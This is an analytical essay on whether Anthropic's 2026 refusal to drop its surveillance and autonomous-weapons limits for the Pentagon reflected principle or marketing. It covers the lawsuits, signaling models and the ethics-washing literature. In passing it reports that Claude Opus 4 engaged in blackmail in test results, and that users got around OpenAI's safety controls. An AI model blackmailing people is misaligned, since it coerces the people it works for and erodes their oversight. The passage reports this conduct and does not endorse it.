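# AI companies' safety positions in disputes with governments: principle or marketing?

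## The accusation that AI safety is marketing, and the dispute that tested it

A few companies sell access to the most capable artificial intelligence systems: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (Claude). Each system runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. Individuals pay by subscription, while businesses pay for what they use and build the models into their own products. Governments also buy access, directly or through contractors.

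Buyers have trouble judging AI models. A model can give wrong answers confidently, repeat biased judgments from its training data or act against its developers' intentions, and inspecting it beforehand cannot reliably rule out these problems. A reputation for care therefore helps a company win customers, and it also helps the company recruit engineers and deal with investors and legislators. Safety branding means publicly presenting a company as unusually careful about the risks of AI. Anthropic has built more of its identity on this than its rivals have. It publishes research on how models affect society, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns for AI safety in long essays and interviews.

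AI companies' safety positions include both public statements and working safeguards. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy, a contract term that lists prohibited uses. A company's safety position can therefore be a property of the model or a clause in the customer's contract.

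The marketing charge is that a company takes or exaggerates a safety position for commercial advantage. The charge predates 2026, but it became much sharper in February of that year, when Anthropic publicly refused the US Department of Defense's demand that it drop two clauses from its usage policy.

### Four things the charge can mean

People who call AI safety "marketing" mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

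The bluntest accusation is that the company does not believe its product is dangerous and says it is only because audiences like to hear it. The useful evidence is emails, internal memos and sworn testimony, which can show whether the company's public and private statements differ. If executives gave the same reasons in private that they later gave reporters, the accusation loses most of its force, but not all, because a careful executive writes emails with a future lawsuit in mind.

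AI companies are also accused of exaggerating the dangers of their models. A warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and Sam Altman, who runs the rival OpenAI, has accused Anthropic of using this to its advantage. Whether the company is sincere hardly matters here, because it can believe a warning that is overstated. Outsiders can check by testing whether the model can do what the company warned about. The Pentagon dispute only partly fits this accusation. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons, which Fortune (2026) reported from his public statement, was that today's systems are "not reliable enough" to run them, a weakness that a company trying to promote its models would have little reason to advertise. His case against surveillance did rest on AI's power, since he argued that AI can now combine location records, browsing history and social ties, each harmless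 alone, into a full portrait of any citizen's life.

Another accusation is regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation so that it serves the regulated company. A testing requirement that a rich laboratory can afford may keep a poor one out of the market. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Assessing it requires examining the bills the company supported and estimating who would have borne their costs. The contract talks with the Pentagon provide little evidence about it, because Anthropic was negotiating terms only for its own product.

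The last accusation, selection, is that executives believe what they say but act on it only when doing so benefits the company. It is the most generous accusation to the company and the hardest to test. One episode cannot settle it. The evidence has to come from a series of cases, including stands the company declined to take and promises it dropped once they began to hurt its business, and from what executives expected to gain or lose when they decided. Critics also speak of ethics washing, or safetywashing, meaning commitments that do not constrain what the company does. A selective company, by contrast, may keep commitments that do constrain it, provided they do little harm to its business.

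Most people who publicly accuse Anthropic do not specify which of these they mean, and some move between several in a single statement. This section describes the events first because nearly every later argument depends on their order.

### The dispute from 2024 to late 2026

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

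The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But at all times, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions are the red lines. The second concerns weapons that find a target, decide that the conditions for attack are met and strike, all without a human decision, a use that the judges sketched in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, hence the name of the case.)

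In August 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he read the existing contracts and concluded that the Biden-era officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention. Ma (2026) reported for Fortune that Michael also told interviewers he was shocked by how much the department relied on Anthropic. Michael led the Pentagon's side of the talks, and both accounts date from March 2026, after the break.

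That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Amodei published an essay the same month calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. He and Michael emailed privately throughout, as press coverage of the disagreement grew.

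On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

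Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access demanded. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He went further than Trump, saying that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

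A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier might enable sabotage of national security systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. The formal papers are dated March 3, and Anthropic received its letter the next day. The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress described the danger as sabotage by "an adversary" in the first, from 2010, and by "any person" in the second, from 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one before Judge Lin in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

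The courts' first rulings differed. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during the United States' war with Iran.

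Meanwhile, other parts of the government grew more willing to work with Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

On August 27, six months after the two posts, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely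 aligned" on Anthropic. BBC News reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that the contractor Palantir runs.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough reason to doubt that the model would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Hegseth celebrated the ruling on X, and Anthropic pointed out that another court had already held the parallel designation unlawful.

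On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. So far, Anthropic has won against the sweeping orders of February but lost against the narrower ban under the 2018 law. Neither court had to decide whether the company's motive was principle or profit, because both cases depended on what the government did and why.

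### Who makes the charge

The best-known accusation is Hegseth's post of February 27. He called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling" and accused Anthropic of "duplicity", words that on their own imply the company didn't believe in its stated position. But he also condemned the company's "ideological whims", which people generally do believe in, and wrote that its "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations. A desire for that kind of control has no obvious connection to selling anything. These three motives are hard to reconcile. Hegseth was also a party to the dispute and needed a reason for the punishment he was announcing.

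Michael came closer than Hegseth to accusing Anthropic of marketing. In the March 2 memo that justified the designation, he wrote that Anthropic "was leveraging DOW's ongoing good faith negotiations for Anthropic's own public relations". This charge is more precise than anything in Hegseth's post. It is about how Anthropic used the talks, so it could be true even if Anthropic fully believed in its position. The memo is weaker evidence because Michael wrote it three days after his superior had announced the penalty. He had also been attacking Amodei personally. Fortune reported that as the deadline approached, Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex".

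Michael's best argument, which doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's position is marketing, is that Congress writes the laws and the Pentagon would not let a single supplier impose rules of its own "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reported the remark, which he made in February. He told DefenseScoop that the department does want guardrails, "tuned for military applications", and that a company that wants to make money from the Pentagon should supply them on those terms. If he is right, a sincere Anthropic should be more troubling than a cynical one, because a cynical company would give way for enough money. The usual reply, that sellers may set conditions and buyers may refuse them, is weaker when the buyer has few alternatives. Claude was then one of the few models cleared for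 certain classified settings, according to a Fortune profile of Michael (2026).

The Pentagon also said it did not want to cross the red lines. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, stated in February that the department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and does not want weapons that operate without human involvement; Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* repeats the statement. This can be used to support the marketing charge, since Anthropic would have been winning praise for refusing uses that nobody intended. But it also weakens the Pentagon's position, because a department with no interest in either use would have given up little by signing. The two sides were fighting over who decides which uses to allow. Amodei also thought the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance.

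Conservatives outside the Pentagon were divided. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of frightening people for advantage, and Trump called it "radical left" and "woke", a complaint about its politics more than its marketing. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, several of them from groups on the right: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Freedom Economy Business Association.

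Opponents of the war make the opposite complaint, that the red lines forbid too little. The surveillance line protects only Americans, and the weapons line lets the military use Claude to choose targets as long as a person makes the final decision. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. He said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part, but that such a use would not have violated the red lines. On this view, the company gains a reputation for restraint by excluding two uses while it continues selling to an army at war. This is a serious charge of being selective, but not of hypocrisy, since Amodei had said openly in February that he did not object to particular operations and wanted Claude to serve the military in nearly everything else.

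### The defense, and the people who need not like Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders point out that its red lines predate the television coverage of February 2026. They were already in the Pentagon's usage policy when officials vetted the company, cleared it for classified work and offered it up to $200 million. After the Pentagon changed its terms in the fall of 2025, Anthropic gave way on most points. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. A company that wanted a public fight would probably have conceded less and offered less help. This is good evidence against disbelief, or at least against the idea that Anthropic made up a conviction when it saw an opportunity. It is weaker evidence against selection, because a restriction that had no downside for two years can be both sincere and convenient.

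Anthropic and the government both sought publicity. If airing a contract dispute in the press shows that a party is performing for an audience, that applies to both of them. Hegseth issued his memorandum on "any lawful use" under a heading that mocked "Utopian Idealism", and newspapers quoted him in January on models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei complained in the emails about statements by senior officials.

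A larger group defends the company without vouching for its motives. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, filed a joint *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and an association of First Amendment lawyers. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, Catholic moral theologians and 149 former judges also filed in the D.C. Circuit. One can believe that Anthropic's stand was purely a publicity stunt and still object to the government's response, since the government could simply have stopped buying from the company. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, pointed out that the government chose a rarely used statute over ordinary ways of ending a contract.

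Some of these supporters had interests of their own. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared the same treatment, without warning or any findings against them, so they had reason to support almost any company the government blacklisted. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed, in their personal capacities. Commercial interest does not easily explain their support, because their employers compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion. However, many engineers in the field share Anthropic's worries and would have been sympathetic before the dispute began.

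## What would separate a principled refusal from a profitable one

A company that only wanted credit for the red lines could have published the same statement on February 26 as one that believed in them. Employers face the same problem when hiring, because they cannot see how productive an applicant will be and every applicant claims to be excellent. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could solve this problem even if students learned nothing useful.

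In his example, one kind of worker produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker won't get that much schooling if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* has to be above 1. The more productive worker will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* has to be below 2. Between those limits, only the more productive workers get a diploma, which makes it good evidence of productivity. If employers set y* below 1, everyone gets a diploma and employers learn nothing from it.

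The diploma distinguishes the two workers because it is harder for the less able one to earn. People can easily forget this when they argue about how much Anthropic gave up. Even a very expensive refusal isn't evidence of principle if a company acting only for profit would also have found it worth the money.

### Cheap talk and costly signals from AI companies

Much of what companies publish about their values costs them almost nothing. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on how investors rate companies' environmental records, contrasts closing a coal boiler with publishing a net-zero pledge. A polluter can publish the pledge as easily as a clean company. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can be honest, but it gives a doubtful audience no reason to change its mind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this to AI companies'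 statements of ethical principles, which cannot show ethical intent unless the companies that make them also reliably behave better. Outsiders also judge companies by conduct that nobody intended as a message.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published posts about international coordination that many readers took as calls for a pause in AI development. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that the posts contained no concrete commitments and that both companies use vague language to please opposing audiences. It calls this a deliberate public relations strategy, but the wording alone can't prove that, because a sincere company might write just as vaguely if it did not yet know what it could promise. Readers can't tell whether the vagueness is strategic or sincere, and that is enough reason to give the posts little weight.

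In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, looked for signals that do cost something. They described four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** spending that the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** a price that the sender goes on paying in the future, such as continued verification of its systems.
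- **Reducible costs:** money spent up front that the sender may earn back, for example on making models easier to interpret.

For a company, reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence of principle, since research that later improves the product is also an ordinary investment.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers if it backs down, whereas Spence's students make the sacrifice when they send the signal. A company that has sent CSET's kind of signal has a selfish reason to keep its word, which makes its promise more believable but its motive harder to read.

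The report used Anthropic and OpenAI as its examples. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The report counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and said the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to set off. OpenAI had published a system card, a document on a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. The report considered this a less successful signal because OpenAI's other conduct, above all the launch of ChatGPT, overshadowed it. It also listed complaints against OpenAI about copyright, the working conditions of its data labelers, and how easily users got around its safety controls.

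The paper praises Anthropic more than the evidence supports. It says Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot to promote good norms in the industry and not to win a larger market share later, but the delay was supposed to reveal the motive. A company that was short of computing power, or afraid that a chatbot's mistakes would embarrass it, might have waited too. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably lost much more revenue than it knowingly gave up.

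Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee. Altman reportedly told her that the report could cause problems for OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating, and tried to have her removed from the board. Toner was among the directors who voted to dismiss him in November 2023. The quarrel may have had other causes, but Altman evidently thought that a think tank's comparison of two companies' caution could do OpenAI real harm, so a reputation for safety already had some value by then.

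Toner has since credited OpenAI as well, calling a pause by the company a positive sign in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, though Axios noted that nothing guarantees either OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. A pause costs a company more the longer it lasts, so it is weak evidence of principle in its first week but would be much stronger evidence by its sixth month.

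### A model of the refusal

Simple arithmetic shows when a refusal is informative. The numbers here are invented and can be read as millions of dollars. Refusing a government's demand costs the company C, which includes lost contracts and any punishment it expects. The company expects the publicity to bring in G. It also values the principle at V, the most it would pay to avoid doing what it thinks is wrong. A principled company refuses if G + V exceeds C. For a purely commercial company V is zero, so it refuses only if G alone exceeds C.

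Suppose a company would lose 200 by refusing a government's demand (C) and gain 300 commercially from the refusal (G). A purely commercial company refuses because it comes out 100 ahead. A principled company also refuses, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. Now suppose the government threatens something much worse, raising C to 2,000 while G stays at 300. The commercial company gives in because refusing would leave it 1,700 worse off. The principled company also values keeping to its principle at 2,500 (V), so it still refuses because G and V total 2,800, and outsiders can now distinguish it from the commercial company.

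But giving in also has a cost for a company that has spent years on safety branding. Some of its engineers and customers chose it for its reputation and may leave if it gives in. If Y is this cost, a commercial company now refuses when G + Y exceeds C. With Y at 1,800, G + Y is 2,100 and C is 2,000, so the commercial company refuses even under the heavier threat.

| Situation | C | G | Y | Commercial company (V = 0) | Principled company (V = 2,500) |
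|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 200 | 300 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Severe threat | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | Yields | Refuses |
| Severe threat, company known for safety | 2,000 | 300 | 1,800 | Refuses | Refuses |

The more a company like Anthropic has built its business on being careful, the less its refusals reveal about what it believes, because giving in would badly hurt that business. A defense contractor with no such reputation would reveal much more by refusing the same demand. But the potential loss also gives the company a reason to hold its position, which should reassure anyone who mainly wants to know whether it will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the same mechanism for governments that want rivals to believe their promises. A public commitment can work because breaking it would damage a reputation the government values, whether or not its leaders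 care about the promise itself.

A company refuses when G + Y + V exceeds C, so a refusal shows that V is greater than C − G − Y. Under the severe threat with no cost of yielding, V must be more than 1,700, so the company must value the principle highly. If Y is 1,800, V need only be more than −100, which is true even of a company with no principles. If a company yields, V is at most C − G − Y. Real companies probably fall somewhere between the two in the table, and many would give up some money for a principle, but not everything. The charge of selection is that V is above zero but too small to change the decision when refusing is expensive.

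Judging a refusal requires knowing what executives expected when they decided. Suppose that refusing would certainly lose a company a contract worth 200 and might also bring a punishment worth 18,000, while the publicity would be worth 300. If executives put the chance of punishment at 10%, the expected cost is 200 + 1,800 = 2,000, and a company deciding on commercial grounds would give in. If they think the government is bluffing and put the chance at 0.5%, the expected cost is only 200 + 90 = 290, and the same company would refuse. It may then suffer the full punishment and appear to have sacrificed itself for a principle, even though it refused for the publicity.

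### How far a refusal should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of probability. Someone who starts out undecided gives even odds that a company is principled or commercial. Suppose that a principled company would refuse 90% of the time (it might sometimes decide that it can do more good by staying involved), and that a commercial one would refuse 30% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the company is principled is

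(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If a commercial company would refuse only 5% of the time, because refusing looks ruinous, the probability that the company is principled rises to about 95%. These percentages are also invented. The result depends on how much more likely a principled company is to refuse than a commercial one, which is 3 times as likely in one case and 18 times in the other. If safety branding has made giving in so bad for business that a commercial company would also refuse 90% of the time, the two are equally likely to refuse, and the observer's estimate should stay at 50%.

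What someone should conclude from a refusal also depends on what they believed before it. If a principled company is three times as likely to refuse as a commercial one, a critic who gives Anthropic a 10% chance of being principled should move to only 25% after a refusal, while an admirer who begins at 90% should move to about 96%. They still disagree after reasoning correctly from the same event, which may be part of why the events of February settled so few arguments. If a principled company were 18 times as likely to refuse, the critic would reach 67%. Evidence that a commercial company would have given in is therefore more useful than further proof that Anthropic refused.

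### Four tests

The terms of the model suggest what to look for in a real dispute.

A loss is evidence of principle only if the company foresaw it. Anthropic had some warning, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors came after the refusal, so the resulting losses belong in C only to the extent that Anthropic's executives expected something like them. Likewise, a surge of new customers cannot have been the reason for refusing if nobody predicted it.

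*Did the company hold the position in private?* A company that argues for a restriction where no customer or reporter can hear, as Yahoo did when it fought a surveillance demand in a secret court, cannot be doing it for immediate publicity. It may still be doing it to keep its employees, who often know about a private position and may leave if the company abandons it.

*Did the restriction predate the publicity?* A company cannot have invented a restriction for a dispute that came later. But the restriction may have begun as branding, so its age is stronger evidence if keeping it also cost the company money, for instance if the company turned down business because of it before any reporter was interested.

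*Does the position hold when it costs money elsewhere?* Each decision with a different amount of money at stake narrows the range for V. If a company gives up revenue for a principle several times, including when few people are paying attention, its behavior is hard to explain with G and Y alone. If it keeps only the promises that cost little, the charge that it is selective looks right. But a company may care much more about surveillance than about, say, the timing of a product release, so dropping a promise about one does not show that it was insincere about the other.

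Companies also change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Standard signaling models assume that the sender's character is fixed, but governments change leaders, and leaders change their aims. A signal that was good evidence about the old leadership may be poor evidence about the new one. They also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty large enough to enforce a promise today becomes trivial once the sender has much more to gain from breaking it. Their subject is the conduct of states, but both problems apply to AI companies, which are growing quickly and taking on new owners. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that both companies were filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's refusal in February reflects the people who ran it then, so it becomes weaker evidence about the company as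 shareholders and executives change.

### When principle and profit point the same way

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. His honesty is good for business, so it does not show whether he acts from duty or self-interest. Kant doubted that people could be certain even of their own motives, since someone who examines them strictly may still miss a selfish one.

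The safety-branded company in the last row of the table is in the shopkeeper's position. Its commercial reasons (2,100 against 2,000) and its principle (2,500 against 2,000) were each enough on their own to make it refuse, so there may be no answer to which one "really" caused the refusal. People in a company can also support the same decision for different reasons, since its founders may care about surveillance, its sales staff about customers and its investors about the share price. For a company, V is roughly the weight that its decision-makers give to the principle.

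The overlap between safety and profit is central to Anthropic's stated strategy, a "race to the top" (Fortune, 2025). The theory is that if customers and employees reward a careful company, its competitors have to become more careful to keep up, and standards rise across the industry. This requires safety to be profitable, because rivals would have no reason to copy a careful company that went bankrupt.

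Evidence that Anthropic profited from its refusal does not count for much against its sincerity, because a sincere believer in the race to the top would hope for that profit just as a cynic would. The theory is also convenient for the company, because nearly any commercial success can count as serving the mission. One test of sincerity is how the company reacts when its rivals catch up. If it wants the whole industry to improve, it should welcome imitation and favor rules that bind everybody, rather than trying to remain the one careful supplier for the sake of its brand. Amodei has called for binding regulation, writing that transparency alone is no longer enough, according to The Next Web. This is some evidence of sincerity, but anyone who suspects regulatory capture will answer that binding rules can also hurt smaller competitors.

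The early evidence on whether the race to the top works was mixed. Anthropic had published unflattering test results for its model Claude Opus 4, including instances of blackmail. Fortune suggested that the reaction to such openness could make other companies less willing to disclose problems. In the months before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Those decisions could not have been reactions to Anthropic's disclosure, but they show that two large rivals felt little pressure to compete on disclosure.

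### Why a bad motive does not make a position wrong

Anthropic's motives don't determine whether its refusal was right. People who call the refusal marketing often imply that it was therefore a mistake, but whether today's AI is reliable enough to fire weapons without a human decision depends on the AI and the weapons, not on what Amodei hoped to gain. And if Michael is correct that elected officials should set the limits on military AI, then Anthropic was wrong to insist on its own limits, however deeply its executives believed in them.

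Motive matters for some purposes. Outsiders often have to take a company's word about things they can't inspect, such as how a model behaved in internal tests, and they should trust it less if it gains from a particular answer. Motive also helps predict what the company will do next. If Anthropic held the red lines only because G + Y exceeded C, it will drop them once the public loses interest or the government offers enough. People who want to praise or blame the company also need to know what it was trying to do. A Pentagon official or legislator deciding whether the red lines are good policy doesn't need to know the company's motive.

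### The objection that sincerity is the wrong question

Scholars who write about ethics washing go further and argue that outsiders should mostly stop asking about sincerity. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes companies that have pages about their values, while product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what they do. The people who wrote those pages may still have been sincere. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Outsiders can check for those without having to judge whether the company meant the pledge.

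Checking only a company's language is less useful. Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. They conclude that OpenAI talks about safety and risk while largely ignoring the vocabulary of academic ethics. That seems to be an accurate description of how the company writes, though the yearly figures are raw counts, which also rise when a company publishes more. A company could also commit itself to strict limits without ever using the word "ethics".

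Legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that a company's sincerity is not enough to rely on. "The problem is not bad faith; it is institutional design," he writes. He believes that Anthropic is serious and says that it resisted a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but he thinks voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI, whose chief executive called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and which announced personalized ads in January 2026.

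Abiri's main evidence about Anthropic is the "constitution" that the company published the same month, a 79-page account of the values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic confirmed to TIME that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it. It therefore played no part in the Pentagon dispute, where the restrictions came from the contract. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties, not "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", should determine the use of AI to choose bombing targets.

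The contract had more force than a statement of values, since the Pentagon fought hard to remove two of its clauses. But those clauses restricted the Pentagon, and Anthropic could waive them whenever it liked. It did give up most of its other restrictions during the talks. The red lines would bind Anthropic too only if someone else had the power to hold the company to them. Critics doubt that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can do this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one author's case that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

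Even so, binding constraints can't replace good motives entirely. Nobody can write a rule for every use of a technology that changes this fast, so the company has to use its own judgment in cases the rules don't cover. Accepting a constraint can also be evidence of good motives, because the company gives up the option to back out later. Patell and Guest call the extreme version a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. For an AI company, this might mean building a restriction into a model so that nobody could remove it on request. Such a restriction would be much better evidence of principle than a contract clause, but it would also make the model harder to sell to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's majority has already counted Claude's built-in restrictions against Anthropic.

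## Private emails, contract terms and the court record

The lawsuits over the blacklisting made public much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon had told each other in private. The emails between Amodei and Michael came out on June 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Most were in the administrative record, the file an agency gives a court to justify its decision, so the government submitted them and Anthropic could not pick out the flattering ones. Judge Lin drew on the emails and on sworn statements from both sides in her 59-page judgment of August 27.

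### What Amodei argued in private

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them, Amodei's reasons were mostly technical. Anthropic's training and testing had persuaded it that Claude was not safe for either disputed use. Amodei gave Michael the two arguments that the public also heard, that the law lagged behind AI surveillance and that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He also warned that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On January 15 he wrote that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

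Michael replied that the limits were "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also objected that the Pentagon does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei held to the two restrictions. According to The Next Web, he pointed out that American law permits domestic surveillance, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would not rule it out. This is the best answer to the Pentagon's public position that mass surveillance is illegal anyway. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) excerpts his February 15 email, in which he began by suggesting that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting. The day before the designation, he complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

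Amodei sounded more alarmed in public. In his January essay he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and in his February 26 statement he combined the argument about reliability with the claim that some uses of AI undermine democratic values. His emails were more deferential, as one would expect from a supplier writing to a customer. But he defended the same two restrictions in public and in private, for overlapping reasons. If the restrictions had been a pose, he would probably have hinted to Michael that Anthropic might drop them for the right price, and Lin described no such hint.

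However, Amodei was writing to the other side in a negotiation that reporters were covering by January, so he had reason to expect that his emails might become public. Michael's sworn account is better evidence, because he had no wish to make Anthropic look sincere. He swore that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders discussed how the Pentagon could get an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic was therefore defending its red lines in private about a month before the news coverage in the court record begins.

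### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Lin relied on a sworn declaration by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, to find that the Pentagon's usage policy had always contained the two restrictions. Kaplan works for one of the parties, but the Pentagon had its own copies of the agreements and did not dispute what he said.

Kaplan is also the source for the finding that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. The government could have contradicted him here too, since Michael had received the drafts. Lin did not list the dropped restrictions, so it is hard to judge how much Anthropic conceded. If the Pentagon had no wish to break those rules, Anthropic gave up nothing of substance by dropping them.

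Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier are easier to verify, because he made them in emails that the government filed. They may have been less generous than they look if Amodei knew how few other models the Pentagon could use for classified work. But at the meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns.

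In his declaration, Kaplan gave another reason for refusing, saying that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is a statement of principle, but it also describes the business risk that a company known for safety would take by giving in, and the declaration does not separate the two.

### The memo that made the marketing charge official

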